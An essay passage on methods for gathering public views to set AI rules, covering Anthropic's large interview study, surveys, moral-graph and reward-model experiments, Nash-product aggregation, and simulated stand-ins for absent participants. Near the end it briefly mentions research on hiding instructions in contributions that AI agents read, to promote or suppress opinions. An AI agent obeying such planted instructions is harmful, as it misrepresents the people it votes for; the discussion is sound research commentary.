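That makes intensity the most important thing to measure, but the published figures show little of it. Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose any of the top four points on the scale, so the 64% who worried about job loss could be mostly slightly worried or mostly terrified. Anthropic could recover some of this information from the original ratings, but even those wouldn't show what people would give up to avoid a harm. For example, Ana and Ben might be equally worried about wrong medical answers, but Ben might still want tailored advice.

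Far more people expressed worries in the survey than in the interviews.

| Worry | Interviews | Survey, everyone | Survey, daily AI users at work | Survey, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 22% | 64% | 54% | 70% |
| Cognitive dependency or atrophy | 16% | 56% | 46% | 62% |

(The interview category for job loss also included other economic worries.) Some of the difference comes from who took part, since people who use AI a lot worry less. But even among people who use AI daily at work, 54% worried about job loss, more than twice the share in the interviews. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the form of the question. When shown a list, people say they are worried about many things they wouldn't bring up themselves.

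An unprompted mention suggests that the subject was on someone's mind, while a list also picks up worries they might have forgotten, so neither figure is the correct one. If an organiser compared a worry from one exercise with a worry from the other, any difference would mostly reflect how people were asked.

### What open interviews add, and what critics doubt

Open answers can suggest rules that nobody had considered. Some interviewees in the survey already relied on AI for emotional support, though therapy and relief from loneliness were among the lowest-ranked hopes. One graduate student told Claude things she couldn't tell her partner and felt as if she were having an emotional affair. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A company that looked only at the ranking might give emotional support little attention.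 With the open answers, it could test, for example, a rule that lets an assistant listen but has it also encourage people to talk to their friends.

Researchers can also use existing transcripts to answer new questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of the same interviews, found that people who reported the largest gains in speed were more worried about losing their jobs. The Public Record survey found that people who used AI daily at work were less worried than non-users. These findings can both be true, since the first compares AI users with each other.

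The most serious objection is that the interviewees were volunteers, existing Claude users who accepted an invitation to talk about AI. A random sample of 80,508 people would have a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points, but interviewing more volunteers doesn't reduce the bias from who volunteers. A random sample of 2,000, with a margin of about 2 points, could easily give a better estimate of what the public thinks. The day after publication, Anthropic changed its claim that 67% of people view AI positively to say that 67% of interviewees expressed net positive sentiment.

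The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* adds that the interviewer was an AI product of the company running the study, and that it asked about positive visions first. Some people may have been too polite to criticise Claude while it was interviewing them. Anthropic admits that the question order may have led people to dwell on the positive, but argues that it can't explain everything. If it did, people would have mentioned hopes and fears about the same subject together equally often for every subject, and they didn't. This is a fair argument about the pattern of answers, but it doesn't show that the overall level of optimism is accurate.

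Claude also coded the transcripts and picked the quotations. If it tended to interpret complaints as milder than people meant them, this could bias the follow-up questions, the categories and the quotations. An outside team could check the coding by having people and another company's model code a random sample of the transcripts. To test the interviewing, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different interviewers, as in the experiment described earlier.

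An earlier trial suggests another reason for caution. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reports interviews with 1,250 professionals, whose transcripts Anthropic released publicly. In the interviews, 65% said that AI mainly worked alongside them and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, the figures were 47% and 49%. The interviewees and the Claude users were different groups, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their habits. Anthropic's terms for later interviews let it combine people's answers with grouped summaries of their Claude use, which could make the comparison better.

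Nearly all the professionals (97%) felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well, but Fell's work with household energy agents showed that people can be satisfied with a representation that gets their views wrong. Others doubt the whole approach. Social Science Space (2026) published a warning that AI tools can undermine research that depends on human connection. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant found the big study's results predictable, because people want AI to do the boring part of their work and fear it will take the interesting part.

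### Statements and votes without an interviewer

Anthropic had earlier asked the public how a chatbot should behave, without an interviewer, in its 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI. People wrote short statements and voted on each other's statements through the website Polis. Statements with broad support across different groups of participants became principles in a "constitution" for training a chatbot. To train a chatbot this way, developers have a language model use the principles to judge which of two answers is better, then train the chatbot on those judgments.

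The public's words thus fed directly into training, unlike those from the 81,000 interviews. But the principles can be too vague to be useful. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) quote statements that AI should always do the right thing, that it should be fun, and that it should not give advice. They were promoting a rival method, so they had reason to pick bad examples, but it is hard to see how a model could choose between two answers by being told to always do the right thing.

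The statement that AI should not give advice is at least clear, and Ana might well vote for it. But her vote wouldn't show whether she would rather have an assistant that gives advice than have no assistant.

### Building a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to find the values behind people's slogans. In their method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about what matters to them in a particular situation, and other participants then compare the resulting values. They tested it on 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation.

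1. Each person picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used.
2. GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the person replied with a slogan or a rule, the model asked what good thing the rule protected, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for doing so.
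3. GPT-4 summed up the answers in a values card, which has a title, a short description and a list of things the person pays attention to when choosing. People could edit the card until they were happy with it.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Each person read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser.
5. If most people said yes, an arrow in the graph linked the first value to the second for that kind of situation, such as advising someone in distress.

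The cards are much more specific than single words. "Honesty" could become a card about admitting how weak one's evidence is, noticing how others might misread one's words, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and the median time was 15 minutes. After Klingefjord and colleagues merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

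They used PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages, to find the leading values. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. Suppose people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D have each won one comparison, but with the usual settings PageRank gives D about 0.47, A 0.34 and B 0.18. A's win over B raises D's score, even if nobody compared D with B.

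Participants liked the process. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked them afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. The method also did better than two Polis votes, each with 300 people, on every legitimacy question the researchers compared. At one point the paper describes the 89% as having endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but people can think a result is fair without agreeing with it.

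The agreement in the graph also depends on GPT-4's stories. GPT-4 was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally good stories for both directions and checking whether the majority view changes. There were also few judgments for each arrow. With three stories each, 500 people could give at most 1,500 judgments, or about 15 per arrow.

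The interview can leave out what a person cares about most. One participant wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl shouldn't do it. The interview turned this into a card about the values behind the statement. Under the winning value in that part of the graph, the chatbot should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and conscience. Many people may find that reply wise, but this participant had a strong preference about what the chatbot should say. Neither the card nor the graph records how bad they would find an answer that helped the girl arrange an abortion.

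Klingefjord and colleagues left it to later work to train a model on the graph, so the exercise had not changed any AI system by the time they published. They put the graph online for anyone to explore. They accept that in some conflicts no value will seem wiser to both sides, and suggest voting or separate models for those cases.

### A reward model for each person

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used conversations to build a separate reward model for each person instead of trying to merge people's values. In one study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched simulated agents gather apples in neighbouring orchards and judged whether one of them was behaving respectfully. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

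The system, which used the now outdated GPT-3.5, first showed people a varied set of examples and asked what they thought of each. The language model guessed which features they had based their judgments on, then suggested others that they might consider. People explained whether these mattered to them, which sometimes meant working out what they thought. The system then looked for the example it was least sure about, using

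uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

which is 1 when the model gives both answers a 50% chance and 0.2 when it gives them 90% and 10%. After the person had explained their view of that example, the model used the whole conversation to judge new ones.

Participants also labelled 50 further scenarios to test the predictions. They often disagreed with each other, which is the main reason to give each person their own model. Blair and colleagues report that the reflective conversations improved accuracy by 9–12% over a version that used only people's comments on the examples.

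However, everyone labelled the scenarios after the conversation. If a suggestion from the model had changed someone's idea of respect, only the version with the full conversation would include that suggestion. The gain could therefore come partly from the system predicting views that it had helped to form. Blair and colleagues might not mind, since they want to help people construct their preferences. But an organiser who wanted to separate this effect from better prediction of people's existing views would have to ask some people for labels before the conversation.

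They suggest that a group could combine its members' reward models openly, for instance by maximising the welfare of the worst-off. But each model's final output is only yes or no. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the sum is the number of people who approve. The Nash product is 1 if everybody approves and 0 otherwise, so a single objection vetoes an option. Using the models' probabilities instead wouldn't help because, like GATE's predictions, they don't measure how much someone cares.

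### What a Nash rule would still need

| Exercise | Who took part | What each person supplied | Effect on an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81,000 interviews | 80,508 Claude users | Hopes and worries in their own words | No specific change named |
| Public Record | 51,993 Americans | Choices from lists and levels of worry | None reported |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Members of the public, on Polis | Statements and votes | Principles for training |
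| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | A values card and three comparisons | None yet at publication |
| Blair and colleagues | 30 people in Waterloo | Comments on examples, and labels | A personal reward model each |

An AI company could use this material to find out which subjects matter to people and to write possible rules. But the company couldn't use it to choose between those rules by their Nash products, because people didn't say how good any of the rules would be for them.

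Suppose a company is choosing between a looser rule and a stricter one for its assistant. Of 100 people, 60 complain that the assistant is too restricted and 40 that it is too permissive. Each person's favourite counts as 1 and having no assistant counts as 0. The table shows the 100th root of the Nash product, which ranks the rules in the same order as the product but is easier to read.

| Utility of the rule people like less | Looser rule | Stricter rule | Winner |
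|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the 60, 0.3 for the 40 | 0.62 | 0.94 | Stricter |
| 0.3 for the 60, 0.9 for the 40 | 0.96 | 0.49 | Looser |

The counts are the same in both rows. To find out which row is closer to the truth, the interviewer would have to add three things:

1. **The same written rules for everyone.** People would rank a few rules for a particular situation, such as a medical question. The open interviews could supply the ideas for these rules.
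2. **A comparison with no assistant.** For each rule, people would say whether it was better than having no assistant.
3. **Lottery questions.** People would answer questions like Ana's, with no assistant as the losing prize.

Ana needed six draws for two rules, but in a large group one draw per rule is enough for each person. The organiser can vary the number of winning tickets at random and find the share of people who prefer the draw at each chance *t*. If this share is F(*t*), and everyone values the rule above zero, then

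average of ln(utility) = −∫₀¹ F(*t*)/*t* dt

and the rule with the highest average also has the highest Nash product. Dividing by *t* gives the most weight to draws with few winning tickets, so the organiser should ask more people about those. This adds only a few questions to a 15-minute interview. To correct for groups that are too small in the sample, the organiser can use a weighted average, as YouGov-style surveys do for percentages.

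The Nash product is harder to use with large numbers of people than with Ana's group. If even one person in a thousand thinks a rule is no better than having no assistant, about 80 of the 80,508 interviewees would give it a utility of zero, making its Nash product zero. With enough people, this would probably happen to every rule. The organiser could set a minimum utility, but the choice of minimum could change a close result. If 5% of people are at the minimum for one rule, lowering the minimum from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the geometric mean of that rule's utilities by 11%.

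The disagreement point is also hard to choose. If the public can't agree, a company will probably keep its current rule. But if that rule counts as zero, anyone made worse off by a change gets a negative number, so the Nash rule would allow only changes that nobody dislikes. Using "no assistant" as zero works better for people who want one. But in the Public Record survey, nearly half of Americans wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even for the tasks they thought AI did best, and some of them might value every rule below zero. A company could avoid this by asking only its users, but then teachers whose pupils rely on the assistant would have no say unless they used it themselves.

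## Whether simulated voices may replace participation

A company that interviews only its own users could add simulated stand-ins for everyone else, including people who avoid AI and people who never saw the invitation. The stand-ins might get these people wrong, but suppose that one of them represents a person accurately.

Chloe is away when her group chooses a rule for medical questions. Her stand-in gives 0.4 for refusal, 0.7 for general information and 1 for tailored advice, which are exactly her utilities. Tailored advice wins, as it would have if she had been there. She has no complaint about the result, but she can still object that nobody asked her, just as she could object if someone forged her signature on a contract she would have signed.

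Someone can also have the authority to decide for a person whose wishes they predict badly. Chloe could ask Ben to vote for her while she is away, and his vote would count as hers even if he misjudged what she wanted. Relatives likewise decide for incapacitated patients, although they often predict the patients' wishes wrongly. Testing how accurately a stand-in predicts a person's wishes therefore can't establish whether its output may count as that person's say.

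### What people lose when a model replaces them

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 proposals to replace human participants in research and AI development with language models. Ten were in favour with few reservations, five were mixed and one was critical. The intended benefits included faster or larger-scale work (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting people from harm (six).

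Better models might remove some obstacles, such as invented facts and poor coverage of minority views. But Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people with a model conflicts with the purpose of participation, however accurate the model is. Participation should represent people's interests, respond to them, and give people power over the process. Simulating participants shifts some of that power to whoever runs the simulation.

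In Chloe's case, the organiser chose the stand-in, wrote its instructions and decided to use its answers in place of hers, all without her authorisation. An organiser who preferred general information could reword the prompt until the stand-in's answers favoured it.

She would also find it hard to hold anyone to account. Ben would have to face her if he voted against her wishes, but nothing would happen to a model that did the same. She could blame the organiser, but only if she found out that a model had answered for her. Agnew and colleagues point out that real participants can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent, resist, and report unethical conduct to a regulator or the press.

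Taking part can matter to people whatever the result, and perhaps most when they lose. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports comments from people who took part in interviews, votes or both. Some trusted the process because they could see how others had voted. One person's trust depended on winning: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". If Ana has argued her case and lost, she at least knows that the others heard it. If a stand-in loses for her, she gets the rule she dislikes without having had a hearing. (The comments come from people who took part, so they can't show how people would feel about being replaced.)

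People may also change their own or others' minds during a discussion. *Habermolt* notes that when agents do the discussing, the people they represent miss most of the exchange that might have changed their views. Chloe might even reject the question and ask why the group needs one rule when the software could apply a different rule to each member. A stand-in asked for three utilities will usually just return them. A better one might raise her objection, but it couldn't refuse to cooperate until the others took the objection seriously.

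Finally, the organiser can appear to have everyone's consent. With numbers for all three members, the organiser can announce that everyone's views counted, and Chloe seems to have agreed to a process she knew nothing about. *Habermolt* warns that agents could distort decisions in this way while making participation look broad, and that the people affected might not notice.

These objections are strongest when an organiser could have asked people but used a model because it was quicker or cheaper. They are weaker when nobody would otherwise speak for the people who are absent.

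### Why leaving people out isn't neutral

If Chloe is absent and has no stand-in, only Ana's and Ben's utilities count, and her favourite rule, tailored advice, comes last. The outcome is the same as if the organiser had recorded that she liked all three rules equally. So leaving her out also means making a fairly bad guess about what she wants.

Public bodies often have to guess what absent people need, as when no shift workers come to a hearing about night buses. The people who do attend may be a poor guide. *AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) cites evidence that participants in public meetings tend to be older, richer and more likely to own a car than other residents. It also describes online hearings in 2022 about redesigning the Boston area's bus network. Elected officials spoke first, then residents had a few minutes each, and most of them asked the agency to keep their own route. Citizens'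 assemblies, which choose members to reflect the population, avoid much of this bias, but they are slow and expensive and can include only a few people at a time.

There is some evidence that adding predicted choices to those of a small turnout can give a better estimate of what the whole group wants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from 267 volunteers in Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policies from the main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The choices of a random 5% of them, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular each policy was with the whole group. Language models trained on those 13 people's choices then predicted the choices of about 50 others from facts such as age, education and political leaning. Adding these predictions raised the figure to about 75%.

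That is a large improvement, but it was measured against volunteers, not Brazilians in general. The models, now old, also predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated people more accurately than those of others. If less educated people are also less likely to take part, the stand-ins would be least accurate for some of the people who need them most.

These replies give an organiser good reason to consider what absent people want, and possibly to use a model to estimate it, but they don't show that the estimate amounts to consent. An official who guesses what shift workers need doesn't claim that they voted for the plan, and the workers can blame the official if the guess is wrong.

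### Stand-ins that people can correct

A stand-in seems easier to defend if the person it represents can correct it. *Habermolt* describes a public website that works this way. Each user has an AI agent, which interviews them and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user and ranks the group's draft statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. The user may not know about the discussion, but can edit anything the agent has written. A weekly email points out the agent's action that another model considers most likely to misrepresent the user.

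Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the agents don't seem to have captured individual views very well. Opinions written from an agent's notes resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't, so the comparison is only suggestive.

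When a user corrected the agent's notes, its later opinions could reflect the change, but similar mistakes in old discussions remained until the user found and fixed each one. This could take more work if the agent had done more for the user.

These users had chosen to have an agent, so authorisation wasn't the main problem. But giving permission once doesn't show that people are monitoring the agent, so an organiser shouldn't treat a lack of corrections as approval.

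### What the public accepts

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested how people in Germany react to AI in public discussions. Each of the 1,850 respondents read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. When AI did a task, respondents were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. Both effects were modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations.

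The effect depended on what people already thought of AI. Those who saw great benefits in it were no less willing to take part, while those who saw great risks were especially reluctant. An organiser who uses AI to run a discussion may therefore drive away people who distrust it. If the organiser then fills their places with simulated participants, AI will represent people who stayed away because of AI. Ana, who distrusts medical software, could easily be one of them.

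Respondents in the experiment only read descriptions of AI, and the AI described helps run a discussion rather than speaking for citizens. People may become more favourable to AI in this role once they have used it, since participants who used the Habermas Machine tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators.

People seem less willing to accept AI when it has more authority. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich on decisions in public administration. People considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently rejected decisions made by AI alone. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2019 survey in eight European countries in which 25% of people favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2024 study, more than 60% of people would accept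 a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight and politicians the rest. The questions differed, so the gap between 25% and 60% doesn't measure the effect of authority alone.

Support in surveys may not translate into votes. In Tama City, near Tokyo, a candidate called AI Mayor received 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. A single AI politician is quite different from a personal agent, though. The 12 people who helped Fell design agents for household energy mostly liked the idea of having one, but at first they all wanted it to give advice and act only with their explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more freedom once they trusted it.

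All of this is indirect evidence about stand-ins for people like Chloe, who never agreed to have one.

### Simulating a biased public meeting

An organiser could try to design a process in which it matters less who turns up, instead of adding simulated people to a meeting. Cho and Wu explored this by simulating meetings about public transport. They used two standard test networks, one with 15 stops and one with 30, and kept travel demand the same throughout.

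GPT-4.1-mini played 64 invented residents in meetings of eight, with eight patterns of attendance. One pattern was representative, and others favoured groups such as wealthy older people, car owners or people who depended on public transport. A planning agent proposed a set of routes. For up to eight rounds, the residents criticised the set and scored it from 0 to 1, and the agent revised it.

In some runs, a plan also had to pass approval rules. Its average score had to be at least 0.55, no more than 20% of demand could go unserved, and no group's service could differ too much from the average. Cho and Wu ran each combination ten times. The table shows results for the smaller network. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest typical result among the eight attendance patterns.

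| Process | Cost to riders | Cost to operator | Trips without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 15.09 | 312 | 98.9% |
| Discussion only | 17.05–17.90 | 122–136 | 71.8–78.1% |
| Discussion and approval rules | 16.71–17.20 | 129–142 | 76.5–79.9% |
| Planning algorithm, no meeting | 16.31 | 116 | 83.8% |

Discussion changed the plans far more than attendance did. It more than halved the operator's cost but made travel worse for riders. The differences between attendance patterns weren't statistically significant. The approval rules narrowed the range of costs to riders, but only slightly narrowed the range for the operator. On the larger network, only 20–50% of plans passed the same rules, so an organiser would have to set new thresholds for each network.

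Without discussion, every attendance pattern led to the same plan. Cho and Wu conclude that attendance can affect the outcome only when there is discussion. But the version without discussion picked a plan from a fixed list using the residents' combined preferences, and the same plan may have come out best for every group. The small differences that appeared with discussion could be random variation in the model's answers.

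Another, less reassuring explanation for why attendance mattered so little is that language models make personas too alike. A simulated retiree with a car and a simulated bus commuter may raise similar points, so it makes little difference which of them attends, whatever would happen with real people. Cho and Wu call their aim "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism". The simulation can help find approval rules that are too strict or too loose, but it can't show that any such rule would protect real bus passengers from a biased meeting.

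Cho and Wu recommend representative synthetic populations as a safeguard where agencies can't ensure balanced attendance. These populations did tend to produce smaller disparities between groups, but the evidence was weak, and no real residents judged the plans.

The planning algorithm in the last row did better than the typical result of every attendance pattern on all three measures, without any meeting. If only the plan mattered, an agency could just run the algorithm. Cho and Wu reply that agencies also have to hold hearings, give reasons and let people contest decisions. This is a good reply, but it also supports having real people at the meeting, since a simulated resident has no interest of its own to defend.

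### Four uses, from suggestions to votes

How serious the objections are depends on how the organiser uses the stand-in's output. The table lists four uses, starting with the one that gives the model the least authority.

| Use | Main safeguards | Objections they address | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding missing concerns | Disclosure, and real people who can add to the list | Appearance of consent | Concerns that nobody thinks of |
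| Testing a draft | Disclosure, and a veto for real people | Appearance of consent, refusing the question | Good drafts rejected too early |
| Weighting a decision | Prior consent, disclosure, and a person who answers for the result | Authorisation, accountability | The value of taking part |
| Casting a vote | Specific consent, a veto beforehand, and ratification afterwards | Authorisation, part of accountability, later changes of mind | The chance to persuade others |

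Simulated voices may help an organiser find missing concerns. For example, a model standing in for a night-shift nurse might suggest that people need quick answers at three in the morning. The organiser can ask Ana and Ben, or an actual nurse, about this without claiming that a nurse said it. There is little need for consent if the model uses no private information, but the organiser should label the suggestion as a model's. Agnew and colleagues would also involve participants in setting the agenda, which matters because a long list of simulated concerns could look complete even if some were missing.

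When testing a draft on simulated participants, the organiser can use their objections and ignore their approval. If a simulated response includes a complaint that the draft is confusing, the organiser can easily check. If the responses are favourable, the organiser still has to show the draft to people, who should be able to reject it, propose another or question whether the group needs a rule at all. The organiser should also publish the drafts that failed the test, because otherwise simulated objections alone would keep people from considering them.

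**Weighting a decision.** At this point the model's numbers can change who wins. It may seem cautious to give a stand-in only part of a person's weight, but the choice of weight can itself decide the result. With a weight of *w* for Chloe, the Nash product becomes

Ana's utility × Ben's utility × (Chloe's utility)^*w*

At full weight, tailored advice beats general information 0.25 to 0.21. At half weight, general information wins 0.251 to 0.250, even though the stand-in reproduces her utilities perfectly. Tailored advice wins only if the weight *w* is above about 0.51. The organiser should therefore fix the weight before seeing any numbers, and publish the result with and without the stand-in.

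Chloe should have agreed to this use in advance and be able to withdraw. If nobody can reach her, Ana and Ben could treat the estimate as evidence about her interests and make the decision themselves. She would still not have taken part in the decision, but she would know whom to hold responsible.

**Casting a vote.** An agent needs the clearest permission to vote, covering particular subjects for a limited time. Most of Fell's participants preferred to give general consent to uses of their agents, be told about each specific use and be able to opt out. This is convenient, but experience with *Habermolt* suggests that few people would opt out. For an important decision, it would be safer to count the vote only if Chloe confirms it. Confirming takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for having an agent, so just notifying her may be enough for minor decisions that are easy to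 reverse.

Before confirming, Chloe should see the options, the agent's choice and its reasons. When people correct an agent, *Habermolt* suggests asking them whether it got their view wrong or they have changed their mind. A wrong view is evidence that the agent needs fixing, but people normally change their minds while making a decision. Fell suggests limiting agents to areas where tests have shown that they represent the person well. Someone also has to be responsible for security, because people can manipulate an agent through the contributions it reads. Gudiño-Rosero studies attacks in which someone hides instructions to the model in a contribution, to promote one opinion or suppress another. Gudiño-Rosero also considers the models tested in Brazil unready for full use as citizens' agents.

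Some stand-ins can't meet these conditions. A stand-in for "night-shift nurses" represents no particular person who could consent. A nurses' association might authorise one if its members could hold the association to account. Future people and animals can't authorise or ratify a vote, so a named human guardian should speak for them and answer for the choice.

Later ratification works only if the group is willing to decide again, with Chloe in the discussion, if she comes back and rejects the vote. When a decision would be hard to undo, the group should wait for her if it can.
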